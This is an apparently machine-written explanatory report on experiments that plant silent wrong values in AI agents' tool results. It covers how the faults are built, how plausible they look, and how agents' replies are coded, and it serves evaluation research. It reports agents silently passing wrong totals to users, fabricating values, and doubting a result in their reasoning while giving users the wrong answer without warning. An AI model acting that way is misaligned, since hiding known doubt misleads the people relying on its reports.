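# Designing plausible silent tool faults and coding how AI agents respond to them

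## How a silent tool fault experiment works

A silent tool fault is a wrong value that a software tool returns to an AI agent in the usual format and without an error message. Researchers plant such faults to measure how often an agent passes the wrong value on to its user, how often it gives the right one anyway, and whether it mentions the problem. The main result is usually the acceptance rate, the share of runs in which the agent uses the wrong value. That rate depends on the model and on many of the experimenter's design choices.

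### Agents, tools and runs

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a web search, a calculator or a query to a shop's database. After receiving a request, the model calls a tool, reads the result, and then either calls another tool or answers. A surrounding program, the agent harness, runs the tools and passes these messages back and forth. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) notes that a test of an agent is always a test of the model and the harness together.

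Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to software, describes how a model calls a tool. Each tool has a name, a description and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool needs. It may also have an output schema, which specifies the fields a result must contain and the type of each, such as a number for the temperature and text for the weather conditions. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the arguments. The tool's result is then added to the text that the model reads before its next step.

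For example, an online shop's support agent might have a tool for looking up orders. A customer asks what order 1047 cost, and the agent calls the tool with that number. The shop's database lists two items in the order, at 199.00 and 49.60, and a total of 248.60. A working tool would return exactly that, but in the experiment the tool returns the same two items with a total of 284.60. Here 248.60 is the true value and 284.60 is the faulty value.

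A run is one complete attempt at a task, here from the customer's question to the agent's last reply. Anthropic calls this a "trial" and calls the full record of messages, tool calls and results a "transcript". Experimenters run each task more than once because a model's output varies between attempts, and an agent that gets the total right once may get it wrong the next time.

### Loud and silent faults

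Some tool failures are loud, meaning the agent can detect them just by reading what the tool returns. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool that fails while running returns a result with an error flag set to true and text explaining the problem, such as a note that a departure date must be in the future. In the shop, a loud fault would be a timeout or a message that the order database is unavailable.

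The error flag stays false when the tool returns the total of 284.60. Every field is present and the total is a number, as the output schema requires. The protocol recommends that the receiving program validate structured results against the schema, and this result passes because the schema constrains a value's type but not its accuracy. An agent can catch the fault only from the content, in this case by adding the two item prices.

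Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how much the error message matters. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, for a total of 1,920 runs, while a layer around the tools injected either a loud fault (a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter) or a silent one. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with a loud fault and 58.8% of those with a silent fault. The rates for the three loud faults were within a percentage point of one another, although each fault calls for a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error channel rather than to the content of a result. The gap supports this, but 58.8% is well above the rate at which the same agents reported problems when nothing was wrong, so content also has some effect.

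### The experiment in order

The experimenter starts by choosing a task with an answer that anyone can check. It matters whether the model could answer without the tool. The support agent needs the lookup to find the total of order 1047, but a model may be able to answer arithmetic and general knowledge questions by itself. To test this, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, first asked the model each question three times without a tool, and counted it as able to answer if at least two answers were right. Repeating a tool's wrong answer to one of those questions is a more serious failing than believing a false order total, because the model could have answered correctly by itself.

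Next, the experimenter runs the real lookup, or lets it run during the test, and records the result as the correct output.

The experimenter then changes only the total, to 284.60, and leaves the order number, the items and the layout as they were. Yang and colleagues likewise altered only the content that bears on the answer. If the layout changed too, nobody could tell which change the agent had reacted to. Experimenters usually make the change with a wrapper, a small program that sits between the agent and the tool. The wrapper in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) draws a random number at each call to decide whether to return the real response, an error message or a modified response. Kraishan's wrapper alters a response once, at the first suitable call after a preset point, and leaves the underlying data alone. With that design, the shop's database would still hold 248.60, and an agent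 that looked up the order a second time would receive the right total.

The agent then continues, unaware of the experiment. It may answer at once, repeat the lookup or move to another step. On longer tasks, the faulty value can affect later steps. For example, if the customer wants a full refund, an agent that uses the lookup result will pay out 36.00 too much.

The last step compares the agent's answer with both the true value and the planted one. Checking against the true value alone would show only that the agent was wrong. If the agent gives the cost as 199.00, for example, it has probably used the price of the first item, and counting that as acceptance would attribute the agent's own mistake to the fault. Only an answer based on 284.60 shows that the agent accepted the planted value.

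Researchers also need to check whether the fault reached the agent. An agent that asks the customer for more details and never calls the lookup has not seen the wrong total. In *SSCBench*, a test built on simulated retail and airline customer service, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) call a run "triggered" once the altered output has reached the agent; the term in this report is "exposed run". In Kraishan's study, the silent fault fired in 97% of the runs meant to contain it, but the missing-tool fault fired in only 71%, because some agents never called the tool. Kraishan dropped the runs in which no fault fired, which left 1,694 of the 1,920.

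### Why the same task also runs with a working tool

The experimenter also gives the agent the same question and instructions with the lookup working properly. These clean runs are the no-fault baseline, without which most numbers from the faulty runs are hard to interpret.

Agents also make mistakes when their tools work correctly. When Yang and colleagues gave six models correct tool output, the models answered 99.8% of arithmetic problems correctly with a code executor and 94.2% of factual questions with web search. On a task where the agent delegated document summaries to a second model, accuracy was only 68.1%, so a wrong summary in a faulty run is weak evidence that the fault caused the error. A clean run can even produce the same wrong answer that the experimenters planted. One of the answers Yang and colleagues planted for a question about the German chancellor was the former chancellor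 Olaf Scholz, and a model that ignored its search results and answered from old training data could well give the same name.

Agents also sometimes flag correct output. Kraishan had a judge, a language model that labels another model's responses, classify the agents' reactions without knowing which runs contained a fault. In clean runs whose tool call had succeeded, agents still treated the result as a problem 26.8% of the time. The 58.8% rate for silent faults is therefore only 32 points higher than the rate for clean runs.

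Random variation between runs can also be mistaken for an effect of the fault. Kraishan compared the final state of each run's simulated environment (files, bookings, account records) with the final state the same model reached on the same task in a fault-free run. The two matched in 60.4% of cases after a silent fault, but two fault-free runs matched each other in only 63.3%, so the silent fault had almost no effect on this measure.

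That last result should not reassure the shop's owner. A lookup only reads the database, so the order record stays the same whatever the agent tells the customer, and a comparison of end states would miss the wrong answer. Kraishan makes the same point about wrong values that an agent reads but never writes. The evidence of how an agent handled such a fault is in its reply.

### What the agent's reply can look like

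Faced with a total of 284.60, the support agent can respond in four broad ways.

| Response | Reply to the customer | Value the customer receives | Warning about the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent acceptance | "Order 1047 came to 284.60." | Faulty | No |
| Silent correction | "Order 1047 came to 248.60." | True | No |
| Flagged doubt | "Our system shows 284.60, but your two items add up to 248.60, so that total may be wrong." | Either or both | Yes |
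| Refusal | "I can't give you a total for this order. Please contact our billing team." | None | Not necessarily |

The silent correction is identical to the reply the customer would have received if the lookup had worked, so the experimenter can't recognise it without knowing what the tool returned. It helps this customer but not the shop, which keeps running a broken lookup.

A reply counts as flagged doubt if it tells the customer the tool may be wrong, whichever value the agent uses. For example, an agent might write that the order came to 284.60 but that this total does not match the item prices. The run counts toward the acceptance rate because the agent used the faulty value, but it is not a silent acceptance because the agent warned the customer. The acceptance rate can therefore be higher than the silent acceptance rate for the same runs, so readers should check whether a reported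 acceptance rate includes replies with a warning.

The agent's reasoning before it replies does not change the label. Yang and colleagues found models that questioned a tool's output in their reasoning, and sometimes had the right answer, but then gave the user the wrong one without any warning. The customer sees no sign of that doubt, so the reply is coded as silent acceptance. Borderline replies, such as a refusal that also mentions a suspicious total, need written coding rules.

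### Where the method comes from

Long before language models, researchers in dependable computing, the engineering of systems that keep working when parts fail, deliberately damaged systems to test their safeguards. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes a setup, similar to that of today's agent experiments, in which an injector plants faults while the system carries out a workload, a monitor follows the execution, and an analyser processes the data. One system it reviews, built at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, exposed one processor to heavy-ion radiation and used a second as a reference, much as agent experiments use a clean run. Netflix later applied the idea to live internet services. *Chaos Engineering* (2017) starts from a measure of the service's normal behaviour and a hypothesis about how a disturbance will affect it. *Principles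 of Chaos Engineering*, last updated in 2019, explicitly adds a comparison between control and experimental groups.

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) brought the approach to language models. It gave five models 300 arithmetic problems along with a calculator result that was sometimes wrong (21, 205 or −25 where the answer was 25), and compared their accuracy with a working calculator and with none. With the broken calculator, accuracy was up to 47% below the best the models managed unaided. The models did not operate the calculator themselves, because its result was already included in the question. Gupta and Kraishan extended the approach to agents that make their own tool calls, and acknowledged chaos engineering as a precursor.

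### Four choices behind every acceptance rate

An experimenter who wants to run the order lookup has to choose a fault, which can look ordinary, like a total of 284.60, or odd, like a total of −248.60. They also have to decide whether the wrong total comes back once or at every lookup, whether the agent fetches it or finds it already in the prompt, and whether the agent's instructions tell it to check. Finally, they need rules for coding the replies, because "284.60, though that looks high" may count as acceptance under one set of rules and doubt under another.

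The way runs are counted can change the result as easily as the other three parts of the experiment. Suppose that in 100 faulty runs the agent calls the lookup in 80 and reports 284.60 in 40 of those. The acceptance rate is 40% of all runs, or 50% of the exposed runs, meaning those in which the agent called the lookup.

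## Kinds of silent fault and how they are built

To plant a silent fault, an experimenter needs a rule that turns the true value into a faulty one, keeping the output's format but changing something the user's task depends on. Many rules do this, and agents respond very differently depending on which one is used. In one arithmetic experiment, 14 models accepted fewer than 6% of faulty sums with the wrong sign but 64% of faulty products with the right sign.

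The table applies the main fault types to order 1047, in which two items at 199.00 and 49.60 make a true total of 248.60.

| Fault type | What the tool returns | What a careful agent could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Small offset | A total of 258.54, about 4% too high | The two prices add up to 248.60 |
| Digit change | A total of 243.60 | The two prices add up to 248.60 |
| Magnitude shift | A total of 2,486.00 | Two modest items cannot cost that much |
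| Sign flip | A total of −248.60 | A purchase cannot have a negative total |
| Swapped entity | A blue phone case instead of a black one | The customer's own description of the case |
| Dropped entry | Only the 199.00 item, with a total of 199.00 | The customer's mention of a second item |
| Added false claim | A note that the customer has returned the cheaper item | The order history shows no return |
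| False report of success | "Refund issued", although no money has moved | A second lookup shows no refund |

The agent can detect every wrong total by adding the two prices, except the one that comes with a missing item. In that case the total matches the listed prices, so the agent needs information from another source to detect the fault.

### Scaling a number up or down

The most exact rule for numbers comes from Yang and colleagues. They gave agents 300 arithmetic problems and a code executor, a tool that runs a program the agent writes and returns whatever the program prints. The problems cover addition, multiplication, division, modulo (the remainder after a division), logarithms and exponentiation, with 50 of each. The executor runs the program correctly, and a wrapper then alters every number in the printed output. If the program printed o, the agent reads a faulty value o′:

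o′ = s × o × r, or o′ = s × o ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100

The number p sets the size of the error. Multiplying by r makes the value larger and dividing by r makes it smaller. The factor s is either 1, which keeps the sign, or −1, which reverses it. For a true value of 250 and p = 4, r is 1.04, and the rule can produce four faulty values.

| | Sign kept | Sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 1.04 | 260 | −260 |
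| Divided by 1.04 | 240.38 | −240.38 |

Yang and colleagues drew p from 1 to 100 for smaller faults and from 101 to 10,000 for larger ones. At p = 100 the answer doubles or halves, and at p = 10,000 it is 101 times too large or too small. They drew p on a logarithmic scale, so half of the smaller faults have p between 1 and 10 and shift the answer by 10% or less. They applied each of the four combinations of direction and sign to 75 problems, so half of all the faults reverse the sign.

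The wrapper applies the same factor to a given problem every time, so running the program again does not reveal the fault. The agent can reveal it by printing a number it already knows. For example, with p = 4 and the sign kept, a program that prints 100 returns 104. A reversed sign is even easier to catch, often without any calculation, because the signs of the inputs determine the sign of a product or quotient, and a positive number raised to any power stays positive.

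Kraishan used a simpler rule that moves a number by 20% to 60%. About two thirds of Yang and colleagues' smaller faults fall below that minimum, so "slightly wrong" refers to different sizes of error in the two studies. Kraishan's environments also allow a different kind of check because they simulate things such as vehicles and trading accounts. For example, a shifted fuel level may exceed the tank's capacity.

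### Acceptance by size, sign and operation

Fault size had a moderate effect on how often agents accepted faults in the code executor test. Averaged over 14 models, agents accepted 35.5% of the smaller faults and 24.5% of the larger ones, even though every larger fault made the answer too big or too small by at least a factor of two. The effect varied considerably between models. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite accepted 23.8% of the smaller faults and 7.0% of the larger ones, while GPT-5.4-nano accepted 60.4% and 54.7%.

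Sign had a much larger effect. Among the smaller faults, the models accepted 56.3% of the values with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. The gap remained on problems that a model had solved without the tool. The acceptance rate on these problems, called the override rate, was 50.9% with the right sign and 15.5% with the wrong one.

The arithmetic operation mattered about as much. These are the acceptance rates for the smaller faults, with both signs pooled:

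| Operation | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Addition | 13.0% |
| Modulo | 15.8% |
| Division | 36.6% |
| Multiplication | 42.7% |
| Exponentiation | 48.0% |
| Logarithm | 57.1% |

The order roughly follows how hard the answer is to check without a tool. Five of the 14 models never accepted a faulty sum. GPT-OSS-120B accepted every faulty logarithm, although about half were negative and all the true answers were positive.

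The pattern differs for exponentiation, where seven models accepted between 48% and 50% of the faulty results. A model would fall in that range if it accepted every faulty result with the right sign and rejected every negative one. Yang and colleagues do not break exponentiation down by sign, so this explanation is an inference, but it is plausible. A negative result is obviously wrong when the base is positive, whereas few people or models can tell at a glance that 3.7 to the power 4.2 is not 260.

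For faults that keep the sign, they report acceptance rates of 20.5% in addition and 64.4% in multiplication. Exactly half of the faults in each operation keep the sign, so the rates for faults that reverse it can be calculated from these and the overall rates.

| | Sign kept | Sign reversed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20.5% | about 5.5% | 13.0% |
| Multiplication | 64.4% | about 21% | 42.7% |
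| All six operations | 56.3% | 14.7% | 35.5% |

The models accepted a product with the wrong sign about as often as a sum with the right sign. A sign flip is therefore an easy fault only relative to other faults on the same problem, and an experimenter cannot assume its acceptance rate will be the same on another kind of problem.

### What the headline rate averages

The 35.5% that Yang and colleagues report for the code executor is the midpoint between 56.3%, the rate for faults that kept the sign, and 14.7%, the rate for faults that reversed it. Equal groups are sensible for comparing the two kinds of fault, but nothing about agents or broken tools makes half the right share of sign reversals. If the same models had responded the same way to a set in which a quarter of the faults reversed the sign, the overall figure would have been about 46%, and with no reversals it would have been 56.3%.

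The mix of faults can also change which model looks worse. On the reported average, GPT-5.4-nano accepts more faults than Qwen3-30B (60.4% against 52.2%). When the fault keeps the sign, Qwen3-30B accepts more (88.2% against 77.1%). Its average is lower because it accepted only 16.2% of the faults that reversed the sign, while GPT-5.4-nano accepted 43.8%. Someone choosing between these models for a tool that never produces negative numbers would want the figures for sign-preserving faults.

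Removing the sign reversals does not guarantee a higher acceptance rate, because the task also affects the rate. Yang and colleagues ran seven models on 871 mathematical word problems with the same range of small errors and no reversed signs, and the average acceptance rate was 21.5%. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 33.4% of the faults on the word problems, compared with 78.9% of the sign-preserving faults on bare arithmetic. The experiment does not isolate the reason, but a word problem may give the agent more to check an answer against, since a price or a number of apples has a plausible range, unlike a bare expression.

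### Changing digits: the broken calculator

The broken calculator of Sun and colleagues used rules that act on the written digits of a number. They generated 300 equations, each with three random integers and two operators drawn from addition, subtraction and multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. The easiest equations used integers between −20 and 20 and the hardest used integers between −1,000 and 1,000. To each correct answer they applied one of three perturbations:

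- Digit replacement changes one digit to another.
- Magnitude shift inserts or removes digits, which moves the answer by a factor between a hundredth and a thousand.
- Sign inversion turns a positive answer negative or the reverse.

One of their example equations, 9 × (20 + 7) = 243, shows how an agent could catch wrong answers. An answer of −243 is impossible because every number in the equation is positive. An answer of 2,403 is too large, since 9 × 27 must be less than 9 × 30, or 270. An answer of 248 is wrong because 9 × 7 ends in 3, so the product must too. But 263 has the right sign, last digit and rough size, so the agent has to work out the product to see that it is wrong.

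All three perturbations sharply cut the models' accuracy, except that GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 handled sign inversion well. Sun and colleagues then asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's output. A later section covers the effect of this change. They mixed in 300 correct outputs so that a model could not score well by rejecting everything, and compared how often the models rejected each kind of faulty output.

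The most obvious perturbation varied by model. GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 rejected sign inversions most readily, GPT-3.5 and Command-R rejected magnitude shifts, and Command-R+ rejected changes to the last digit. Most models caught a wrong last digit more often than a wrong digit elsewhere, as a person doing mental arithmetic would.

Sun and colleagues also compared two measures of how wrong an answer is. The numeric difference is the gap between the true and faulty values, and the string difference is the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other. Changing 123 to −123 gives a numeric difference of 246 with one edit, while changing 123 to 119 gives a numeric difference of 4 with two edits. Across the faults, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.49. Rejection rates rose clearly with the string difference but showed no comparable relation to the numeric difference. Sun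 and colleagues take this as support for the view that language models recall arithmetic as strings of characters and do not reason about quantities.

Their own results on sign inversion limit that explanation. Adding a minus sign takes one edit, as does replacing a digit, yet GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 caught the minus sign far more easily. Something besides the number of changed characters must matter, most likely whether the answer breaks a rule that the model can apply without calculating.

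The string difference may also help explain why fault size had only a moderate effect in Yang and colleagues' test. Scaling an answer with several decimals changes most of its digits even when the error is small. For example, multiplying 437.219 by 1.04 gives 454.708, which differs in five of the six digits. A 4% fault and a 4,000% fault can therefore look about equally wrong as strings.

Every model rejected far fewer faults when the true answer was above a million, so an experimenter who draws larger operands will report a higher acceptance rate with the same perturbations. The models also caught faults more often on equations they could solve easily, although the larger models rejected most faulty outputs even on equations they could not solve. Newer models have since overtaken all five, but most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested resisted reversed signs, as GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5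 had.

### Swapping one entity for another

Tools that return names, categories or options need a different rule, the entity swap, which replaces the true entry with another of the same kind. The swap keeps the format automatically because the replacement is also a valid entry. Yang and colleagues, for example, put the wrong person's name into web search results. The next section covers the graded versions of that test.

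In *SSCBench*, He and colleagues altered one field at a time in the records that customer-service tools return, and left the stored record unchanged. They chose faults that the agent would have some way to catch. One moves the return date of a flight booking earlier, which can put it before the outbound flight shown in the same record. Another flips the category of a payment method, which then conflicts with the payment identifier next to it, though the agent can only notice this if it knows what the identifiers mean. A third substitutes a different option, such as another colour or size, for an item the customer ordered. This conflicts with the shop's product record, but the agent must first work out which product variant the customer ordered.

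*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts such swaps into finer types. Its test replays workflows from an e-commerce platform. In one example, a user mainly watches local football videos, and a tool that should label their interest as "local sports" returns "blockchain" because one of the videos mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. The table applies the paper's six fault types to the shop.

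| Fault type in *RITE* | Rule | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Category sibling drift | Another category at the same level | Hiking boots become running shoes |
| Category granularity mismatch | A broader or narrower category | Hiking boots become footwear |
| Entity near-duplicate | A similar but different real entity | This year's boot becomes last year's model |
| Profile attribute drift | A wrong attribute for the right entity | The customer's size 42 becomes 44 |
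| Numeric bucket shift | A neighbouring valid range | A price band of 100–150 becomes 150–200 |
| Semantic synonym drift | Similar wording with a different business meaning | "Refundable deposit" becomes "refunded deposit" |

Zhang and colleagues chose the substitute by taking a compatible value from another case or by applying a transformation designed for that fault type. The substitute had to match the field's type and schema, look plausible in its place and change the field's meaning for the task. A value from another case has the advantage that the platform really produced it. The third requirement rules out harmless swaps. For example, a broader category such as "footwear" is a fault if the agent has to recommend a waterproof boot, but it may be harmless if the agent only has to route the customer to the right department.

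*RITE* defines a seventh type of fault, the outdated value, but leaves it out of the test. A price that was right last month fits the schema and can lead to a wrong answer, but an agent cannot recognise it as old without dated evidence, and the agents in *RITE* see none. Outdated values do occur in practice. *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for testing agents against injected faults, gives stale database records as an example of a fault in real deployments, and *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists tools that return an old cached copy among the failures reported in public software projects. Leaving outdated values out keeps the test fair to the agent, but it also means the test does not measure a fault that users will meet.

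### Dropping or replacing part of a result

A tool can also mislead an agent by returning less than it should. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 multi-step tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, injecting nine types of fault across 2,100 runs. Its "partial success" fault cuts rows from a result, or rescales the numbers in a web response, while the call still appears to succeed. In one task, the agent had to add up revenue from a file. The tool returned half of the rows, and the agent summed them and reported 32,000 when the true total was 48,750.

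The agent's arithmetic in that run was correct, and every row it read was genuine. To catch the fault, it would have had to count the rows in the file another way or notice that the data stopped partway through the period. Truncation is harder to detect from the result alone than a wrong number is, because it leaves no inconsistency.

Partial success led to more wrong answers than any other fault in the study. Kaynar and colleagues call an answer fabricated if it asserts a wrong or unsupported value, and 38.3% of partial-success runs ended that way. The rate was 15.3% when the agent had no permission to read a file, because agents then usually reported that the data was unavailable. Fabrication is broader than acceptance, since it includes wrong values that the tool never returned, so the 38.3% is not directly comparable with Yang and colleagues' acceptance rates.

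Kraishan's wrapper also drops elements from lists and replaces single fields, keeping the type and shape of the result. An agent could notice that a list is shorter than it was a moment earlier, or that a stock symbol does not belong to the company the user asked about. Kraishan's 58.8% detection rate for silent faults combines these two kinds of fault with the shifted numbers, so a different mix of the three could have given a different figure, as with the two signs in the code executor test.

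Some studies go further and return results that no agent could reasonably use. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), a query for an account balance can come back with the status "ok" and either a string of random symbols in place of the balance or no data at all. Neither result includes an error signal or a wrong value that the agent could pass on. Such tests measure whether an agent invents an answer when it has none, so the benchmark uses only fictional accounts, patients and flights, whose true details the model cannot know from its training. Because these tests do not measure whether an agent accepts a plausible wrong answer, including them in an acceptance rate would mix two different failings.

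### Adding a false claim to a text

When a tool returns prose, the experimenter can corrupt it by changing its claims. Yang and colleagues did this in a task where the user asks an agent for summaries of three documents. The agent delegates the work to a second model, the sub-agent, which returns a five-sentence summary of each document without the source text. In one condition, they replaced a headline claim. For example, they changed the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, to say that the model relies on convolution, when it actually relies on attention. In the other condition, they kept all the original claims and added a false one, such as that the paper shows the Transformer is good at summarising documents.

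A language model drafted the 45 correct summaries and the 90 corrupted versions, and the researchers reviewed all of them. Each corrupted version had to contain exactly one edit, have five sentences and 90 to 160 words, and keep at least 85% of the correct summary's content words (92% where the edit added a claim). A replaced claim had to differ from the original claim by more than a number. An added claim had to be absent from both the correct summary and the source abstract. Without rules like these, a corrupted summary might differ from the correct one in length or style, and an agent might react to that instead of to the falsehood.

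The agents accepted 40.1% of the replaced claims and 27.3% of the added ones. All 14 models accepted added claims less often than replaced ones. On documents whose main claim a model could already state correctly without the tool, the rates were 26.8% for replaced claims and 19.9% for added ones.

Agents may leave out an added claim just to shorten the summary, so we can't conclude that they are better at spotting additions. The grading for added claims depends only on whether the false claim appears in the agent's final summary, so an agent that cut it for brevity counts the same as one that recognised it as false. A headline claim is much harder to omit, because a summary of the Transformer paper has to say what the Transformer is. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by measuring how often agents carry over a true minor claim from a correct summary. If that share were also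 low, brevity would account for much of the difference.

Acceptance can be high when the agent cannot leave the claim out. In another test by Yang and colleagues, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts using a sub-agent's reading report, in which the researchers had changed the one sentence that decided the answer. The models chose the planted answer in 94.7% of the runs in which they received the report.

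### Reporting success when nothing happened

A false report of success corrupts what an agent believes it has done, whereas the faults described so far corrupt what it reads. In He and colleagues' version, a customer asks to change a flight, the agent calls the update tool, and the tool returns the status "success". But the wrapper has blocked the update, so the stored reservation still shows the old flight. *AgentRobustBench* lists the same failure, under the name "silent no-op", among those developers have reported in real agent software.

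This fault takes more care to build than one that returns a wrong number. If the agent retries the update and the wrapper lets it through, the fault disappears and the agent's claim that it changed the flight becomes true. He and colleagues therefore had the wrapper recognise a repeated request by its reservation, flight changes, cabin and payment method. They also kept the tool's normal validation, so an invalid request still produced an error. If the wrapper had accepted invalid requests, the agent could have noticed odd behaviour unrelated to the fault.

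The agent can't tell from the word "success" that the update failed, and it has no true value to compare the message with. It has to look up the reservation again to see that the flight is unchanged. Similarly, in the shop, a support agent could tell a customer that their refund is on its way when it isn't, and the customer might not find out for a week.

### Making sure the fault matters

A fault rule can run as designed and still leave the tool's result unchanged. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, the partial-success fault fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, usually because the tool had returned something the rule could not shorten, such as a single row. The 38.3% fabrication rate includes these runs, so the rate for results that lost data is probably higher.

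Experimenters can catch most such cases in advance. Yang and colleagues drew a new error size whenever the faulty number matched the true one after rounding to three decimals, and they dropped 29 word problems in which the fault would have disappeared the same way. Kraishan ran a self-test on every task before collecting data. It checked that the clean condition never produced a fault and that each fault fired exactly once, no earlier than planned. It also checked that the silent fault changed the value but not its type or the underlying records, and that the same inputs always gave the same result.

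None of these checks measures whether the change matters to the user. Sun and colleagues account for this by calling a tool error critical only if the output deviates from the correct one by more than some threshold, beyond which the final result gets worse. The threshold depends on the question. A faulty total of 258.54 for order 1047 gives the customer a wrong answer if they ask what the order cost, but the right answer if they ask whether they spent more than 200. In the second case, an agent that relies on the total makes no mistake that a grader could see.

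## Controlling how plausible the fault looks

An agent may reject a faulty value because it checked the value or because the value was absurd. An acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how believable the faults were. Plausibility depends on several things the agent can compare a value with, and experimenters can check each one separately.

### Five layers of plausibility

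The table uses order 1047 again, whose true total is 248.60. For this example, the 49.60 item is a phone case. Each faulty result fails one layer and passes the layers above it.

| Layer | Requirement | How to check it | Faulty result that fails here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid format | The result has every declared field | Schema validator | A record with no total |
| Right type | The value is the kind of thing that belongs in its place | Type check, plus a reader for names and text | A total of 1047, which is the order number |
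| Normal range | The tool could return this value on an ordinary day | Comparison with clean results | A total of −248.60 |
| Consistency | Nothing else in the result contradicts the value | Recalculation and comparison of fields | A total of 284.60 |
| Background knowledge | The value fits what the agent knows about the world | Blind raters and pilot runs | The phone case at 349.60, with a matching total of 548.60 |

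A result with the phone case at 59.60 and a total of 258.60 would pass all five.

Format is the easiest layer to check because a validator can automatically compare the result with the declared schema. tianpan.co's *The Fault You Never Inject*, a blog post on testing agents, argues that every planted fault should pass this check, since a fault that fails it tests the validator rather than the agent. This holds for systems that run a validator. If results go straight to the model, the agent does see the malformed record, but a missing field is close to a loud fault.

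A validator can confirm that a total is a number, but not that it is a price rather than an order number. The problem is greater for tools that return prose, because any wording counts as valid text. The experimenter can replace the true answer with another item of the same kind from a list, such as one politician with another. Alternatively, a reader who does not know the true answer can say what kind of thing the altered passage names.

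For the range layer, the experimenter needs a record of what the tool returns when it works. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, built one automatically for a program that watches tool results for faults. Their software inferred rules from 400 fault-free workflows, for example that a price is always positive, that a status field takes one of a few values, or that one date never comes before another. It kept only rules that held in every clean sample, and most kinds of rule also needed a minimum number of samples. An experimenter could check planted faults against similar rules before showing them to an agent. Rules learned from limited data can reject values that are only unusual, and this software flagged 1.39% of correct results.

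The experimenter has to decide whether a fault should contradict the rest of the result, and then check whether it does. He et al. require a fault to state something false about one fact while leaving the rest of the result's meaning intact. This can deliberately leave a contradiction, as with the early return date in their flight bookings. In the shop, if only the total changes, it no longer matches the two prices, and the agent can find the fault by adding them. If one item's price changes too, the sum is correct and the experiment no longer tests whether the agent checks the arithmetic. An experimenter who does not look for contradictions may run one of these experiments while believing it is the other.

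A program can't determine whether someone could spot a fault from background knowledge, but blind raters can help. The experimenter mixes clean and faulty results, hides which are which, and asks people to pick out the faulty ones. If the raters do no better than chance, they can't see anything wrong with the faulty results. Human ratings are only a rough guide to what a language model will find suspicious, because a model may know more dates and formulas than the raters but be worse at noticing an odd price.

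*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) used language models as raters to help produce believable documents that contradict professional knowledge in health, psychology and economics. A model screened 150 multiple-choice questions, kept the 142 that allowed a plausible conflict and, for each one, chose the wrong option most likely to pass for the truth. A model judge later scored the documents for plausibility. In a multiple-choice test, five models were most likely to follow the new psychology documents and least likely to follow passages from FaithEval, an older collection of openly false evidence. They also pointed out the conflict least often with the psychology documents. The collections contain different questions, so plausibility may not fully explain these differences.

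Pilot runs try the faults on a few agents before the main experiment. They show whether any agent accepts a fault, and whether agents that doubt it are reacting to the false value or to an unintended flaw such as a stray character. Pilots can also bias the result, because keeping only the faults that fooled the pilot agents selects for a high acceptance rate. Piloting on different models from those in the main experiment, and writing down in advance the rules for dropping a fault, limits this bias.

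### Three levels of false search results

Yang and colleagues varied plausibility in their test of agents with web search. They took questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions labelled by how quickly the answers change. They removed 14 yes-or-no questions because these do not allow several distinct wrong answers. Of the remaining 418, 147 had answers that never change, 127 had slow-changing answers and 144 had fast-changing ones.

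The agent wrote its own queries and could search repeatedly. Each search returned up to five results, each with a title, a web address and an excerpt. Before the agent saw them, a language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rewrote the titles and excerpts that bore on the answer so that they supported a wrong one. Every question had one wrong answer for each of three levels:

- A confusable value is real, and was either once correct or easy to mistake for the right answer. For the current German chancellor, it was the former chancellor Olaf Scholz.
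- A transplanted value is the correct answer to a different FreshQA question. In the chancellor example, it was "11".
- An invented value is a made-up name or an extreme number or date. The chancellor became "Teslan Fengrave", and in another case the year 1971 became 54543.

The invented names were built from syllables that follow real naming conventions. A language model then checked that each name was plausible in its context and did not belong to a real person or thing.

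Fourteen models went through all the questions three times at each level. The rates below cover only exposed runs.

| Planted value | Mean acceptance rate | 95% confidence interval | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusable | 68.0% | 65.3–70.7% | 41.1% (Gemini-3.7-flash) | 83.4% (GPT-5.4-nano) |
| Transplanted | 12.6% | 10.5–15.0% | 4.6% (Gemini-3.7-flash) | 19.7% (Qwen3-30B) |
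| Invented or extreme | 36.9% | 33.2–40.4% | 20.9% (Gemini-3.1-flash-lite) | 50.3% (Gemma-4-12B) |

The agents accepted confusable values more than five times as often as transplanted ones. With the same models, questions and search tool, an experimenter could report an acceptance rate of 13% or 68%, depending on the type of wrong answer used. The override rates showed the same order.

Stronger models had the same problem. Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the questions, with confusable values, to four frontier models (Grok 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4). These models accepted between 49% and 59% of the values, which is lower than the 14-model average.

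Even within one level, plausibility depended on how fast the answer to the question changes. Pooled over the 14 models, agents accepted confusable values 59.7% of the time when the answer never changes, 66.1% when it changes slowly and 76.6% when it changes fast. An old answer to a fast-changing question was true not long ago, so an agent has good reason to think it could still be true.

### Why the levels do not form a single scale

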